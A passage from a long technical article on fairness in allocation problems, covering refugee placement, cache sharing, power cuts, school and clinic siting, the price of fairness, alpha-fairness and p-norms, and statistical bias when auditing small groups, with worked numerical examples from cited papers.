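| With amplifiers and reserves | 95% | 97% | 97% |
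| Perfect foresight, with targets | 97% | 99% | 99% |

The targets lowered employment by at most three percentage points and helped the worst-treated groups a great deal. Across the three ways of setting targets, random assignment and employment maximisation each left some group with less than half its target in several tests. By contrast, the lowest average ratio of a group's result to its target was 91% in the Dutch tests with amplifiers, and 92% in the American tests with both amplifiers and reserves.

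The loss in total employment was small partly because different groups often gain similar amounts from the same towns. Suppose a person from one group has a 70% chance of work in one town and 40% in another, and a person from a second group has 68% and 39%. Maximising employment gives the better town to the first person. Swapping them lowers the expected number in work by only 0.01, but raises the second person's chance from 39% to 68%. In the earlier example, where A gained twice as much as B from the better location, the maximin targets reduced total employment by 10%.

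These results measure predicted employment, so they depend on the predictions being accurate. If the model overestimated a small group's chances, the group could meet its target in the predictions even if few of its members found work. When the paper appeared, agencies in Switzerland and the United States were using methods that maximise employment, not the versions with group targets.

### Arrivals that nobody can forecast

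Freund and colleagues assume that the agency knows how likely each kind of person is to arrive. Zargari, Nekouyan Jazi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Allocation with Multi-Class Arrivals*, drop this assumption. In their model, an operator has a fixed supply, such as computer storage, and requests arrive one at a time from several groups. For each group j, the operator knows only that a unit of supply is worth between 1 and θⱼ to whoever requests it. It doesn't know how many requests will come, or in what order.

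The algorithm reserves part of the supply for each group so that the first group to arrive can't take everything. Within each reserve, it accepts a request only if the request's value exceeds a threshold, which rises as the reserve runs out. For proportional fairness, Zargari and colleagues prove that the best reserves are proportional to 1 + ln θⱼ.

The method was tested in a simulation of a 100-megabyte cache that stores Wikipedia pages in English, French and Japanese. A page's value was its popularity, and the values of θ for the three languages were 116, 178 and 254. The formula reserves about 31%, 33% and 35% of the space for these languages, respectively. Without any fairness requirement, the best algorithm can guarantee about 1/6.5 of the total value achievable with perfect foresight. With the strictest proportional fairness possible, the guarantee falls to about 1/18.5. These guarantees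 cover the least favourable sequence of requests, so typical results should be better.

In the simulation, the utility-based fair methods gave the languages nearly equal space, while the method with no fairness rule favoured the language with the highest values. Moving towards maximin gave more space to languages with lower values and reduced total value, because maximin equalises benefits rather than space. If a megabyte is worth 4 to one group and 1 to another, maximin gives the second group four-fifths of the space.

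Zargari and colleagues also tried a fixed quota of a third of the space for each language. This divided the space much as proportional fairness did but produced much less value, because a quota accepts a group's first requests regardless of their value.

### Power cuts

After a storm damages transmission lines, a grid operator may have to cut some customers' supply to avoid overloading the remaining lines. Operators usually minimise the total cut, Σdᵢ, which can leave a few customers with most of it. Sundar and colleagues keep the physical limits of the grid but minimise Σdᵢᵖ instead. For p = ∞, they minimise a ceiling t on every customer's cut, as in the linear program for the school.

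Suppose an overloaded line needs 10 megawatts of relief. Each megawatt cut from customer A relieves it by a full megawatt, but a megawatt cut from B or C, who are farther away, relieves it by only half a megawatt. The solutions are:

| Objective | Cuts to A, B, C (megawatts) | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| p = 2 | 6.7, 3.3, 3.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| p = ∞ | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5 |

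The max-norm halves A's cut but raises the total by half.

Sundar and colleagues simulated 9,765 scenarios in which five lines were broken on a standard 14-node test grid. Each group is a single point of demand, with no information about who lives there. Under the usual objective, the Gini index of the cuts averaged 0.86, where 0 means all customers lose the same amount and 1 means one customer bears the whole cut. Giving two customers double weight lowered the average only to 0.85, because it mostly moved their cuts to other customers.

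As p rose, customers' distributions of cuts across all the scenarios became more similar. But the grid's limits prevented full equality, and exactly equal cuts were possible in only 634 scenarios. A higher p also did not always make the cuts fairer, by the Gini index or a second measure.

The total outage sometimes rose sharply. The table shows the largest increase reported in any scenario, as a multiple of the minimum total, next to the largest mathematically possible with 11 customers.

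| p | Reported increase | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.38 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 101.84 | 3.95 |
| 5 | 1,420.98 | 5.81 |
| 10 | 7,280.17 | 7.65 |
| ∞ | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The figures for p = 2 to p = 10 cannot be correct. The allocation with the minimum total is always available, so the chosen allocation cannot have a higher p-norm than that one. With n customers, this limits the total to n^(1 − 1/p) times the minimum. The error may be numerical, since very small cuts raised to a high power are almost zero, and the software may stop before it finds the optimum.

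The figure for the max-norm is possible only through levelling down, and it requires 11 customers. The paper counts 10, for which the limit would be 9. The total cut can rise by ten times the minimum only if one customer originally bore the whole cut and the max-norm solution then cut all the others by the same amount without helping that customer. This solution counts as optimal because the max-norm depends only on the largest cut. The operator can avoid it by choosing the lowest total among the allocations that minimise the largest cut.

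### School places and the problem of whole pupils

School places, unlike cuts to electricity supply, can only be allocated in whole numbers, so it can be impossible to meet every group's target, even when the targets are modest.

Suppose 100 pupils live around a lake, alternating between group A and group B. There is a school with one place between each pair of neighbours, and the schools alternate between good and poor. Each pupil can attend only the two nearest schools. If one pupil goes to the school on their clockwise side, the next pupil finds it full and must also go clockwise, and so on around the lake. So either everyone goes clockwise or everyone goes anticlockwise. One direction gives all 50 good places to A, and the other gives them all to B. Choosing the direction by coin toss would give each group 25 good places on average, but no single assignment gives both groups 25.

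One extra place solves the problem. If a good school admits both of its neighbours, about half the pupils can go clockwise and the rest anticlockwise, leaving a poor school on the far side of the lake empty. One group then gets 26 good places and the other gets 25.

Santhini, Munagala and colleagues (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for School Assignment*, prove that a limited number of extra places is always enough. Each pupil has a benefit between 0 and 1 from each school, and the groups may overlap. Their simpler method has three steps:

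1. Allow pupils to be split between schools, and find the best assignment under the chosen group objective, such as proportional fairness. Each group's total benefit becomes its target.
2. Find an assignment that meets these targets while splitting few pupils. There is always one in which the number of split pupils is no greater than the number of schools plus the number of groups.
3. Send each split pupil to whichever of their schools benefits them most.

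No group falls below its target, because the last step can only help the pupils it moves. Some schools go over capacity, but the total excess is at most one place per school plus two per group. A city with 30 schools and five groups would need at most 40 extra places, however many pupils it had. A slower method switches direction partway along chains of pupils, as in the lake example. Its total excess depends only on the number of groups and grows with the square of that number.

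If schools can't add places, even checking whether every group can reach a given minimum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem remains NP-hard with only two schools if there are many groups.

A school could still receive many of the extra pupils. Cembrano, Moraga and Verdugo (2025), in *Near-feasible Fair Allocations in Two-sided Markets*, limit the excess at each school and accept small shortfalls for groups in return. If each pupil belongs to at most one group, they guarantee an assignment in which every group's total benefit is within α of its target and no school exceeds its capacity by more than δ, provided that:

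1/(α + 1) + 1/(δ + 2) ≤ 1/2

A policymaker can therefore choose among these combinations:

| Every group's total is within | Extra pupils at any school, at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |

One unit of benefit is the most that any pupil in the group can gain from a school. The limits do not grow with the number of pupils, schools or groups, but they loosen if the policymaker classifies pupils in more than one way, such as by income and by ethnicity, because each classification adds another 1/(α + 1) to the left-hand side. With two classifications and at most four extra pupils per school, α rises from 2 to 5.

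Cembrano and colleagues also show that no fixed guarantee can reduce either number to zero. In rings like the one around the lake, one group can miss its target by half its members if no places are added. Ensuring that every group meets its target can require many extra places. Suppose ten pupils from ten different groups all want the only place at one school, and each group's target is a tenth of a place. Any group whose pupil is turned away misses its target, so the school would need nine extra places.

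These bounds protect large groups better than small ones. A shortfall of just under two hardly matters to a group of 500, but a group of two could lose almost everything within the same limit. How useful it is to relax capacity also depends on the service. A class of 30 can easily take one more pupil, but a hospital cannot treat an extra patient with a machine it doesn't have.

### Where to put a clinic

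When an agency builds a facility, every group shares the same site but may have to travel a different distance to reach it. Guo and Zhou (2026), in *Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games*, study rules for placing a facility on a line to minimise the largest group cost. That cost can be a group's total or average distance, and the choice between them can move the site considerably.

Suppose three groups live along a road, with eight people in group A at kilometre 0, four in group B at kilometre 6, and two in group C at kilometre 10. The table compares three sites for a clinic.

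| Site | Total distance for A, B, C | Average distance for A, B, C | Distance for everyone combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometre 0 | 0, 24, 20 | 0, 6, 10 | 44 |
| Kilometre 2 | 16, 16, 16 | 2, 4, 8 | 48 |
| Kilometre 5 | 40, 4, 10 | 5, 1, 5 | 54 |

The combined distance is smallest with the clinic at kilometre 0, the largest group total is smallest at kilometre 2, and the largest group average is smallest at kilometre 5. Totals give larger groups more influence, so at kilometre 2 each member of C still travels four times as far as each member of A. Averages ignore group size, so minimising the largest one moves the clinic from kilometre 2 to kilometre 5, even though each of the eight people in A then travels 3 kilometres further and only the six people in B and C travel 3 kilometres less.

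Guo and Zhou also consider people who lie about where they live. If one member of C claimed to live at kilometre 30, the group's average location would appear to be kilometre 20, and minimising the largest average distance would put the clinic at kilometre 10, next to C. Their alternative method moves along the road from left to right. At each point, it finds the largest number of people from any one group at or behind that point and the largest number from any one group still ahead. It puts the clinic at the first point where the first number is at least as large as the second. For average distances, it divides each group's count by the group's size before comparing.

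Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, but the rule can choose a site that isn't the best one. In the example, it chooses kilometre 0 for both measures, so the largest total is 24 instead of 16 and the largest average is 10 instead of 5. Guo and Zhou prove that the result is never more than twice the optimum, and that no rule without randomness can guarantee better if it also prevents people from gaining by lying. The best previous guarantee was three times the optimum.

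With two clinics and equal weights, the corresponding limit for group totals is one less than the number of people, or 13 times the optimum for the 14 people here. With three or more clinics, no such rule that treats people alike has a limit. An agency that can check addresses can avoid these losses by choosing the best site for whichever measure it prefers.

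## What does it cost on average, and can a softer norm cost less?

Simulations give very different answers about what worst-case rules cost. Protecting every refugee group lowered total employment by at most three percentage points, while minimising the largest power cut could multiply the total outage by ten. The price of fairness puts such losses on a common scale. Write B* for the highest total benefit of any allocation, and B_F for the highest total among allocations that satisfy the fairness rule. Then:

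additive price = B* − B_F

multiplicative price = B* / B_F

relative loss = 1 − B_F / B*

Bachmat and Livni Navon use the first two. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the third in *The Price of Fairness* (2011) and use it again in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012). The additive price keeps the units of the benefit, such as missed diagnoses. The other two allow comparisons between problems of different sizes. A multiplicative price of 2 is the same as a relative loss of 50%.

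### One hundred places

Suppose a training programme has 100 places and two groups of applicants, equal in size and each much larger than 100. A trainee from the first group has an 80% chance of finding a job afterwards, and a trainee from the second has a 20% chance. Each group's benefit is the number of its trainees who find jobs.

| Rule | Places (first, second) | Successes (first, second) | Total | Additive price | Multiplicative price |
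|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise successes | 100, 0 | 80, 0 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional fairness | 50, 50 | 40, 10 | 50 | 30 | 1.6 |
| Maximin | 20, 80 | 16, 16 | 32 | 48 | 2.5 |

Maximin equalises the groups' successes, so the group with the lower success rate gets four times as many places. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the groups' benefits. With *a* places for the first group and *b* for the second, that sum is log(0.8*a*) + log(0.2*b*), which equals log *a* + log *b* plus a constant. The success rates affect only the constant, so the best split is even.

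If the second group's success rate were 1%, maximin would give it about 99 places. Each group would have about one success, for a total of about 2 and a multiplicative price of about 40. Proportional fairness would still split the places evenly and produce 40.5 successes. Compared with that split, maximin would give the second group half a success more and the first group 39 fewer, which is the kind of exchange Harsanyi objected to.

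For equal groups with constant success rates, the total is 100 times the harmonic mean of the rates under maximin and 100 times their ordinary mean under proportional fairness. The harmonic mean falls to zero if any one rate does, while the ordinary mean of two rates is always at least half the higher rate.

### When one group is harder to predict

A low success rate does not always mean a group has less need. Suppose a clinic has 90 appointments for two groups of 1,000 patients each, and 100 people in each group are ill. The first group has good records, so the clinic can pick out 100 patients who each have an 80% chance of being ill. The second group's records contain no useful information, so each of its members has a 10% chance.

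The clinic can find at most 72 ill people, which it does by giving every appointment to the first group. Under maximin, it gives 10 appointments to the first group and 80 to the second, and finds eight ill people in each, for a total of 16. The other 72 appointments in the second group go to healthy patients. Under proportional fairness, the clinic gives each group 45 appointments and finds about 40 ill people.

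Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this pattern is general. They call the better-predicted group tail-dominant above a risk level t₀ if, at every cut-off from t₀ up, at least as large a fraction of that group as of the other has a predicted risk above the cut-off. Maximin then gives the resource to at least as large a fraction of the harder-to-predict group. The proof assumes that:

- the groups do not overlap, and the predicted risks are accurate on average within each group;
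- each group's places go to its highest-risk members;
- capacity is small enough that both groups' cut-offs stay above t₀, and extra places would still help either group.

When the two groups have equal rates of need, the result also applies to equal opportunity, which requires that people who need the resource have the same chance of getting it in each group. Both rules then go beyond demographic parity.

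A second theorem measures how far beyond. Suppose the fractions of the two groups above each cut-off differ by at least η over the relevant range, and fewer than η of either group's members have risks within any interval of width β. If t₂ is the cut-off in the harder-to-predict group, that group's selection rate is higher by at least ηβ/t₂. For groups of equal size, and with a somewhat stricter limit on bunching, the additive price is at least:

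ηβ/8 + ηβ²/(4t₂)

Both quantities grow as t₂ falls, because the clinic then gives appointments to people who are very unlikely to be ill. But the guaranteed minimum is often tiny. With η = 0.01, β = 0.02 and t₂ = 0.05, it is 4.5 successes per 100,000 people. The price grows without bound only as the clinic's knowledge about one group approaches nothing and the predicted risks of that group's members approach zero.

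Their two simulations show more moderate costs. Each has two groups of equal size, and the second group has fewer people with high predicted risks. The resource reaches 1% of the population in the first simulation and 15% in the other. Success means giving the resource to someone who needs it.

| Rule | Second group's share, 1% capacity | Successes per 10,000 people | Second group's share, 15% capacity | Successes per 10,000 people |
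|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise successes | 0% | 1.6 | under 20% | 11.7 |
| Proportional fairness | about 50% | 1.3 | about 48% | 11.2 |
| Maximin | just under 75% | 1.1 | 57% | 10.8 |

The paper's text gives such figures per 1,000 people, but its probabilities correspond to figures per 10,000. Maximin loses 31% of the successes at the lower capacity and 8% at the higher one, while proportional fairness loses 19% and 4%. The predicted risks also differ between the simulations, so capacity may not explain the whole difference in losses.

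### Bounds that hold for any problem

The 2011 paper by Bertsimas and colleagues gives limits on the relative loss that don't depend on the details of the problem. It considers n parties, which can be individuals or groups. The main results assume that every party would get the same maximum benefit if the allocation served that party alone, and that any mixture of two feasible outcomes is also feasible, as it is when lotteries are allowed. The relative loss is then at most:

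maximin: 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

proportional fairness: 1 − (2√n − 1)/n

| Parties | Maximin, largest loss | Proportional fairness, largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 9% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% |
| 9 | 64% | 44% |
| 25 | 85% | 64% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |

For large n, maximin may keep only about 4/n of the best total, and proportional fairness about 2/√n. Bertsimas and colleagues use a computer network to show how such losses arise. In their example, nine users send data along a line of five links, each with a capacity of 1. Five users each need a different single link, and the other four need all five links. Serving only the first five gives a total of 5. Maximin gives everyone 0.2, for a total of 1.8, which is 64% less. The total falls because each unit of capacity given to a user who needs all five links takes a unit from each of the five single-link users.

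*The Price of Fairness* left a gap between its bound for proportional fairness and the true worst case whenever √n is not a whole number. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025), which Cao, Ding and Granot first posted in 2023, lowers the bound for two parties from 8.6% to 6.7%.

The training programme loses far more than this, 60% under maximin and 37.5% under proportional fairness, because its groups have unequal maximum benefits of 80 and 20. Bertsimas and colleagues have a more general formula that depends on the ratio of the highest maximum to the lowest. For two parties and the programme's ratio of 4, it limits the loss under maximin to 60.5%. For proportional fairness, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives a limit of 37.5%, which equals the programme's loss, so no two parties with those maxima can lose more. They also find that the bounds rise as the maxima become more unequal,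 and are highest when one party could gain a great deal and the others very little.

Rescaling the benefits so that every group has the same maximum can hide the total benefit lost to fairness. If the programme measured each group's successes as a fraction of that group's maximum, the total would be 1 for every split of the places, and fairness would appear to cause no loss. Such rescaling calls for the same caution as relative improvement. Cao and colleagues accept it when the units are arbitrary, but not for life-years, flight delays or money.

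### Why proportional fairness keeps at least half

For two groups of equal size, Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that proportional fairness keeps at least half the maximum number of successes, apart from a term for errors in the predictions. This is because no feasible change from the proportionally fair allocation can raise one group's benefit by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Moving to the allocation with the most successes can lower one group's benefit by at most 100%, so it can raise the other's by at most 100%, and the total can at most double.

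Proportional fairness also guarantees the worst-off of two equal groups at least half of what maximin would give it, because the same property means that switching to maximin can at most double either group's benefit. In the training programme, the worst-off group has 10 successes instead of 16. With n equal groups, both guarantees weaken from a half to 1/n, which is little protection when there are 25 groups.

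The guarantee also depends on group size. Bachmat and Livni Navon weight each group's logarithm by its share of the population, so that splitting a group in two at random does not change the result. With these weights, the guaranteed fraction of the maximum is the population share of the group that the success-maximising rule favours. Suppose that group is 10% of the population and has a success rate of 80%, while the other group's rate is 1%. Proportional fairness gives the smaller group 10 of the 100 places and produces 8.9 successes, about 11% of the maximum.

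Prediction errors can also weaken the guarantee. If the predictor's calibration error is α (roughly how far predicted risks differ from actual rates within each group), the guarantee is α less than half the maximum. In the simulation with 1% capacity, the maximum was 1.6 successes per 10,000 people, and half of that is 0.8. A calibration error of one in 10,000 is larger than this, so it would leave no guarantee.

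Finally, the argument depends on being able to mix allocations. Suppose an agency must choose between two indivisible projects, one with benefits of 10,000 and 1 for two groups, the other with benefits of 101 for each. Proportional fairness favors the project with the larger product of benefits, which is the second (10,201 against 10,000), so the total benefit is 202 instead of 10,001. If the agency could choose by lottery, proportional fairness would give each project a chance of almost exactly one half, and the expected total would be about 5,100.

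Proportional fairness can also be written as a discount on total benefit. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that its score equals the logarithm of total successes minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here the two distributions are the groups' shares of the population and their shares of the successes. In the training programme, this is the same as multiplying the total by a factor that is 1 when the groups have equal successes:

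| Places (first, second) | Total successes | Factor | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 80 | 32 | 1.00 | 32.0 |
| 50, 50 | 50 | 0.80 | 40.0 |
| 60, 40 | 56 | 0.70 | 39.2 |
| 100, 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the penalty form, this approach has no weight λ to set how much benefit a gain in fairness is worth, so an official who thinks the discount is too harsh or too lenient cannot adjust it.

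### Counting only the people a group could reach

Bachmat and Livni Navon's other proposal changes the measurement instead of the norm. Ordinary equal opportunity divides a group's successes by the number of people in the group who need the resource. Their "achievable" version divides by the most successes the group could have if it received the entire supply, and requires this fraction to be equal across groups. They argue that people the clinic could not have found anyway should not affect the requirement.

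The clinic could find 72 ill people if it gave all 90 appointments to the first group, or nine if it gave them all to the second. Giving each group 45 appointments finds half of each maximum, so the result is the same as under proportional fairness.

With m groups, this rule keeps at least 1/m of the best total. The proof uses a lottery that gives the whole supply to one group chosen at random. Each group expects 1/m of its maximum, so the lottery satisfies the requirement. Its expected total is 1/m of the sum of the groups' maxima, and no allocation can produce more than that sum. The proof assumes that the groups do not overlap and that the clinic can use a different selection rule for each group.

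The bound cannot be improved. With five equal-sized groups, one with a success rate of 80% and four with 0.8%, the rule selects people at the same rate from every group. This produces 16.6 successes per 100 places, just under 21% of the maximum of 80.

The average loss is smaller partly because the rule requires less. The second group at the clinic has as many ill people as the first, but its target falls from 100 people to nine because the clinic knows so little about the group. Relative improvement has the same weakness when a group's records are sparse.

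### When fairness costs little

Fairness does not reduce the total benefit if a place is worth the same to whoever receives it, because every way of filling the places then gives the same total. There is also no loss if the allocation with the highest total already satisfies the fairness rule. Bertsimas and colleagues cite a 2009 proof that the loss is zero for a class of feasible sets called polymatroids, as long as no benefit is wasted, though they consider the condition restrictive.

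More often the loss is small because the people who gain places are similar to those who lose them. A clinic that maximises successes uses the same cut-off for both groups, so the last person it selects from each has the same predicted risk. Suppose each group has ten patients at every percentage point of risk near the cut-off. Moving ten appointments from one group to the other replaces patients with others whose risk is one point lower on average, which loses 0.1 successes. If the clinic moves 100 appointments, the average difference in risk rises to ten points and it loses 10 successes.

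Moving ten times as many appointments therefore increases the average loss 100-fold, and the first reductions in a disparity cause almost no loss. A clinic that cannot accept the loss required for full equality may still be able to close half the gap with about a quarter of that loss.

### What limited data adds

These calculations treat the success rates as known. In practice, developers estimate them from a sample, and estimation error causes a further loss. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study this for a single linear model that must serve two groups. A lender might need such a model because people commonly interpret US credit law as forbidding separate models for protected groups. A model is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other model reduces either group's error or the gap between them without increasing another of these three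 quantities.

The earlier income example shows what happens. Groups A and B have losses of 4 + (θ − 1)² and 6 + (θ − 3)², where θ is the slope that both must share. A developer who gives the groups equal weight wants θ = 2. Suppose the sample leads to an estimate of 2.1:

| Slope | Loss, A | Loss, B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (intended) | 5.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| 2.1 (estimated) | 5.21 | 6.81 | 6.01 |

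The average loss barely changes, but A loses 0.21 and B gains 0.19. A developer who put 45% of the weight on A and 55% on B would choose a slope of 2.1, so the sampling error has in effect changed the weights. Fallah and colleagues prove that estimation can affect the groups this unevenly even with the best possible estimator. They also bound the distance between intended and actual group errors along the whole frontier at once. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

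The best way to divide a sampling budget depends on what the developer already knows. If the developer knows the distribution of applicants' characteristics and lacks only their outcomes, they should collect more data from groups with a higher weight, noisier outcomes or more varied characteristics. If they don't know those distributions either, and the groups differ greatly in how characteristics predict outcomes, they should make the samples more equal in size, even if they care more about one group.

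A measured price of fairness includes sampling error as well as the real conflict between groups. If two models differ by 0.01 in average loss, the developer may not be able to tell which is more accurate, and more data could change the answer.

### Alpha-fairness

Maximising the total, proportional fairness and maximin all belong to one family, alpha-fairness, which the economist Anthony Atkinson studied in 1970. It chooses the allocation that maximises:

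Σ uᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

where uᵢ is group i's benefit and α, which here has nothing to do with calibration error, sets the aversion to inequality. With α = 0 this is the total. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the sum of logarithms takes its place. As α grows, the result approaches maximin. For the training programme:

| α | Places (first, second) | Successes (first, second) | Total | Total if the second rate is 1% |
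|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 0 | 80, 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 80, 20 | 64, 4 | 68 | 79 |
| 1 | 50, 50 | 40, 10 | 50 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 33.3, 66.7 | 26.7, 13.3 | 40 | 8.9 |
| ∞ | 20, 80 | 16, 16 | 32 | 2 |

An α of 2 loses 89% of the successes when the two groups' rates are 80% and 1%, though it looks like a mild compromise at 80% and 20%. As the second rate approaches zero, so does the total for any α above 1. For any α below 1, the second group's benefit shrinks toward zero as a fraction of what maximin would give it, and is already about one-eightieth at α = 0.5 and a rate of 1%. Only proportional fairness (α = 1) protects both the total and the worst-off group in this example.

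Bertsimas and colleagues show that, with many parties and equal maxima, the guaranteed fraction of the total shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α + 1)), where n is the number of parties. The lowest benefit, as a fraction of its maximin level, can shrink in proportion to n^(−1/α). If the number of parties rises 64-fold, proportional fairness (α = 1) weakens the first guarantee by a factor of 8 and the second by a factor of 64. With α = 2, the factors are 16 and 8.

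They suggest that managers use these curves to choose one value of α in advance and apply it to every decision. In air traffic control, for example, airlines have strongly competing interests and would be unlikely to accept a rule whose balance between efficiency and fairness changed from day to day. But the training programme shows that fixing α is risky, since the same value can cause a small efficiency loss in one case and a severe one in another. An agency should therefore calculate the loss over a range of plausible cases before it commits to a value.

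### p-norms between the sum and the maximum

When the entries are losses, such as power cuts or travel distances, the Lp norm makes a similar compromise. For m groups with losses x = (x₁, …, xₘ):

max xᵢ ≤ ‖x‖ₚ ≤ m^(1/p) max xᵢ

The upper limit holds because each of the m terms in the sum is at most the largest loss raised to the power p. It follows that the allocation with the smallest p-norm has a largest loss of at most m^(1/p) times the lowest achievable. As with the power cuts, its total loss is at most m^(1 − 1/p) times the minimum. With 25 groups, the limits are:

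| p | Largest loss, as a multiple of the best possible | Total loss, as a multiple of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| ∞ | 1 | 25 |

The two limits always multiply to 25, so tightening one loosens the other. Both limits are worst cases, and actual allocations usually do much better. Still, a moderate exponent offers less protection than it may seem to. With 25 groups, p must be at least 34 to guarantee that the largest loss is within 10% of the lowest achievable.

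A p-norm of losses also behaves differently from alpha-fairness when a group receives nothing. With α of 1 or more, a benefit of zero gives a score of minus infinity, so maximizing the score avoids that outcome whenever possible. A p-norm with finite p gives even the worst loss a finite penalty, which large enough reductions in other groups' losses can outweigh.

### Cascaded norms

A single exponent treats each group as one unit. A cascaded norm uses two, an inner exponent p that combines the losses of people within each group and an outer exponent q that combines the groups:

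(Σ_g (Σ_{i∈g} xᵢᵖ)^(q/p))^(1/q)

This is useful in clustering, where the task is to choose a few centres, such as clinic sites, and assign each person to the nearest one. With p = q = 1, the norm is the sum of everyone's distances to their centres. With p = 1 and q = ∞, it is the largest such sum for any one group.

When q equals p, the formula reduces to the ordinary p-norm over all individuals, and group labels have no effect. The labels matter more as q rises above p, so an agency can choose q based on how much it trusts them.

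On the earlier road, eight people in group A are at kilometre 0, four in B are at kilometre 6 and two in C are at kilometre 10. The table shows the best site for one clinic with p = 1, and how far that site moves if a clerk records one member of C as belonging to B.

| q | Best site | Everyone's total distance | Largest group total | Shift after one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | km 0 | 44 | 24 | 0 km |
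| 2 | km 1.6 | 47.2 | 17.5 | 0.4 km |
| ∞ | km 2 | 48 | 16 | 0.6 km |

Setting q = 2 achieves most of the drop in the largest group total from 24 to 16 kilometres. The worst-off group travels 1.5 kilometres more in total than with q = ∞, but the wrong label moves the site about a third less. If the labels were close to random, q = 1 would be better, because a higher q would increase total travel to protect groups that exist only in the records.

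## What goes wrong when groups are small, overlapping or unknown?

If groups are small, the largest measured disparity tends to be too large, because chance alone produces big differences in small samples. An incomplete list of groups can make it too small, because the maximum covers only the groups listed. Wrong group labels and missing outcomes can also hide a disparity.

### Why the largest estimate is too high

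Suppose a college receives applications from 20 groups of 100 people, and every applicant has the same 20% chance of admission. The standard error of each group's admission rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04, so a typical group's rate differs from 20% by a few percentage points. But the lowest of the 20 rates is on average about 7 points below 20%, and the average gap between the highest and lowest is about 15 points. An auditor who looks for the largest shortfall will usually find a substantial one, even though the college treats every group alike.

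Errors in the 20 rates go in both directions, so they mostly cancel in an average but not in a maximum, which picks out the group with the worst luck. Dividing the same 2,000 applicants into more groups increases the largest apparent shortfall, from an average of about 2 points with five groups of 400 to about 17 with 80 groups of 25.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower find the same upward bias in all six summary measures they examined, including the maximum and the variance. In one simulation, they divided 5,000 people evenly into five to 150 groups, and the bias grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even when the true disparities are the same. A developer might then accept worse predictions for everyone to remove a difference that does not exist.

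Lum and colleagues propose a correction for the variance, because the size of its bias is known:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

At the college, the true variance between groups is zero and the observed variance averages 0.04² = 0.0016. Subtracting the average squared standard error removes the bias. If the result is negative, it is set to zero.

Confidence intervals need a second correction. They are often calculated with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing records and repeats the calculation on each. Every new sample adds another round of chance variation, so the college's bootstrapped variances would average about 0.0032. Lum and colleagues subtract the variation from both rounds. In simulations with 100 groups of about 50 people, their 95% intervals contained the true variance at least 93% of the time, compared with between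 0% and 68% with only one correction. On census income data, uncorrected intervals indicated that a model's true positive rate differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

This correction doesn't work for the maximum, whose bias depends on the unknown true rates. The bias is small when one group's true rate is far below the others', because that group will nearly always have the lowest observed rate. It is most misleading when the true rates are equal. The corrected variance is also a poor substitute for the maximum if an auditor cares about the worst-off group, because it averages over groups and can dilute one large shortfall.

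### How small is too small?

An auditor can put a confidence interval around each group's rate instead. For a group of 100 with a 20% rate, a 95% interval extends about 8 points in each direction. With 20 groups, though, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Widening the intervals to about 12 points in each direction cuts this chance to roughly 5%, but the auditor would then miss a real 10-point shortfall more often than not.

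Some recent methods adjust the test to the size of the group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) replaces fixed thresholds with two tests, one for large samples and a Bayesian one for small samples. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how high a group's rate of negative decisions must be for a test to detect a disadvantage. For a very small group, even a rate of 100% may not be enough. If a college rejects 80% of all applicants, there is a 5.5% chance (0.8¹³) that every member of a group of 13 is rejected by luck alone. At the usual 5% threshold, rejecting every member is therefore statistically significant only if the group has at least 14 members. If the auditor corrects for 20 comparisons, the minimum is 27.

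Many real groups are small. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of 5,000 patients with diabetes. Of the 2,689 women, 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Eight of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity have fewer than ten patients, and nearly half have fewer than 25.

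Analysts often drop small groups or merge them into an "other" category. This makes the maximum more reliable, but the maximum then excludes any group left out, however badly the system treats it. Lum and colleagues object that dropping small groups may further marginalise already marginalised people. An auditor who reports a wide interval for a small group at least shows that nobody knows how the group is doing.

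Another option is to pool data across groups. Herlihy and colleagues estimate each group's result with a regression that has terms for single attributes, such as age, and for combinations of attributes. A penalty shrinks the terms that the data do not support. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 therefore also uses data on other women, other patients over 80 and other Hispanic patients. They report that this is considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) tests a related method, which was not the best on any dataset but was the only one to beat both raw group rates and a simple Bayesian baseline on all of them.

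However, pooling can also hide the exclusion of a small group. Suppose a pooled model predicts a 20% selection rate for a group, and rates typically differ from such predictions by 5 points. If nobody in the group is selected, a standard formula combines the observed rate of zero with the prediction:

estimate = (1 − w) × 20%, where w = 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.16/n)

The estimate is about 2% for a group of 600, 8% for a group of 100 and 18% for a group of six. The 18% figure may be the best guess, since six rejections are weak evidence. But if the college does exclude the group of six, pooling makes the exclusion look like a shortfall of 2 points.

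### When two fair attributes hide an unfair combination

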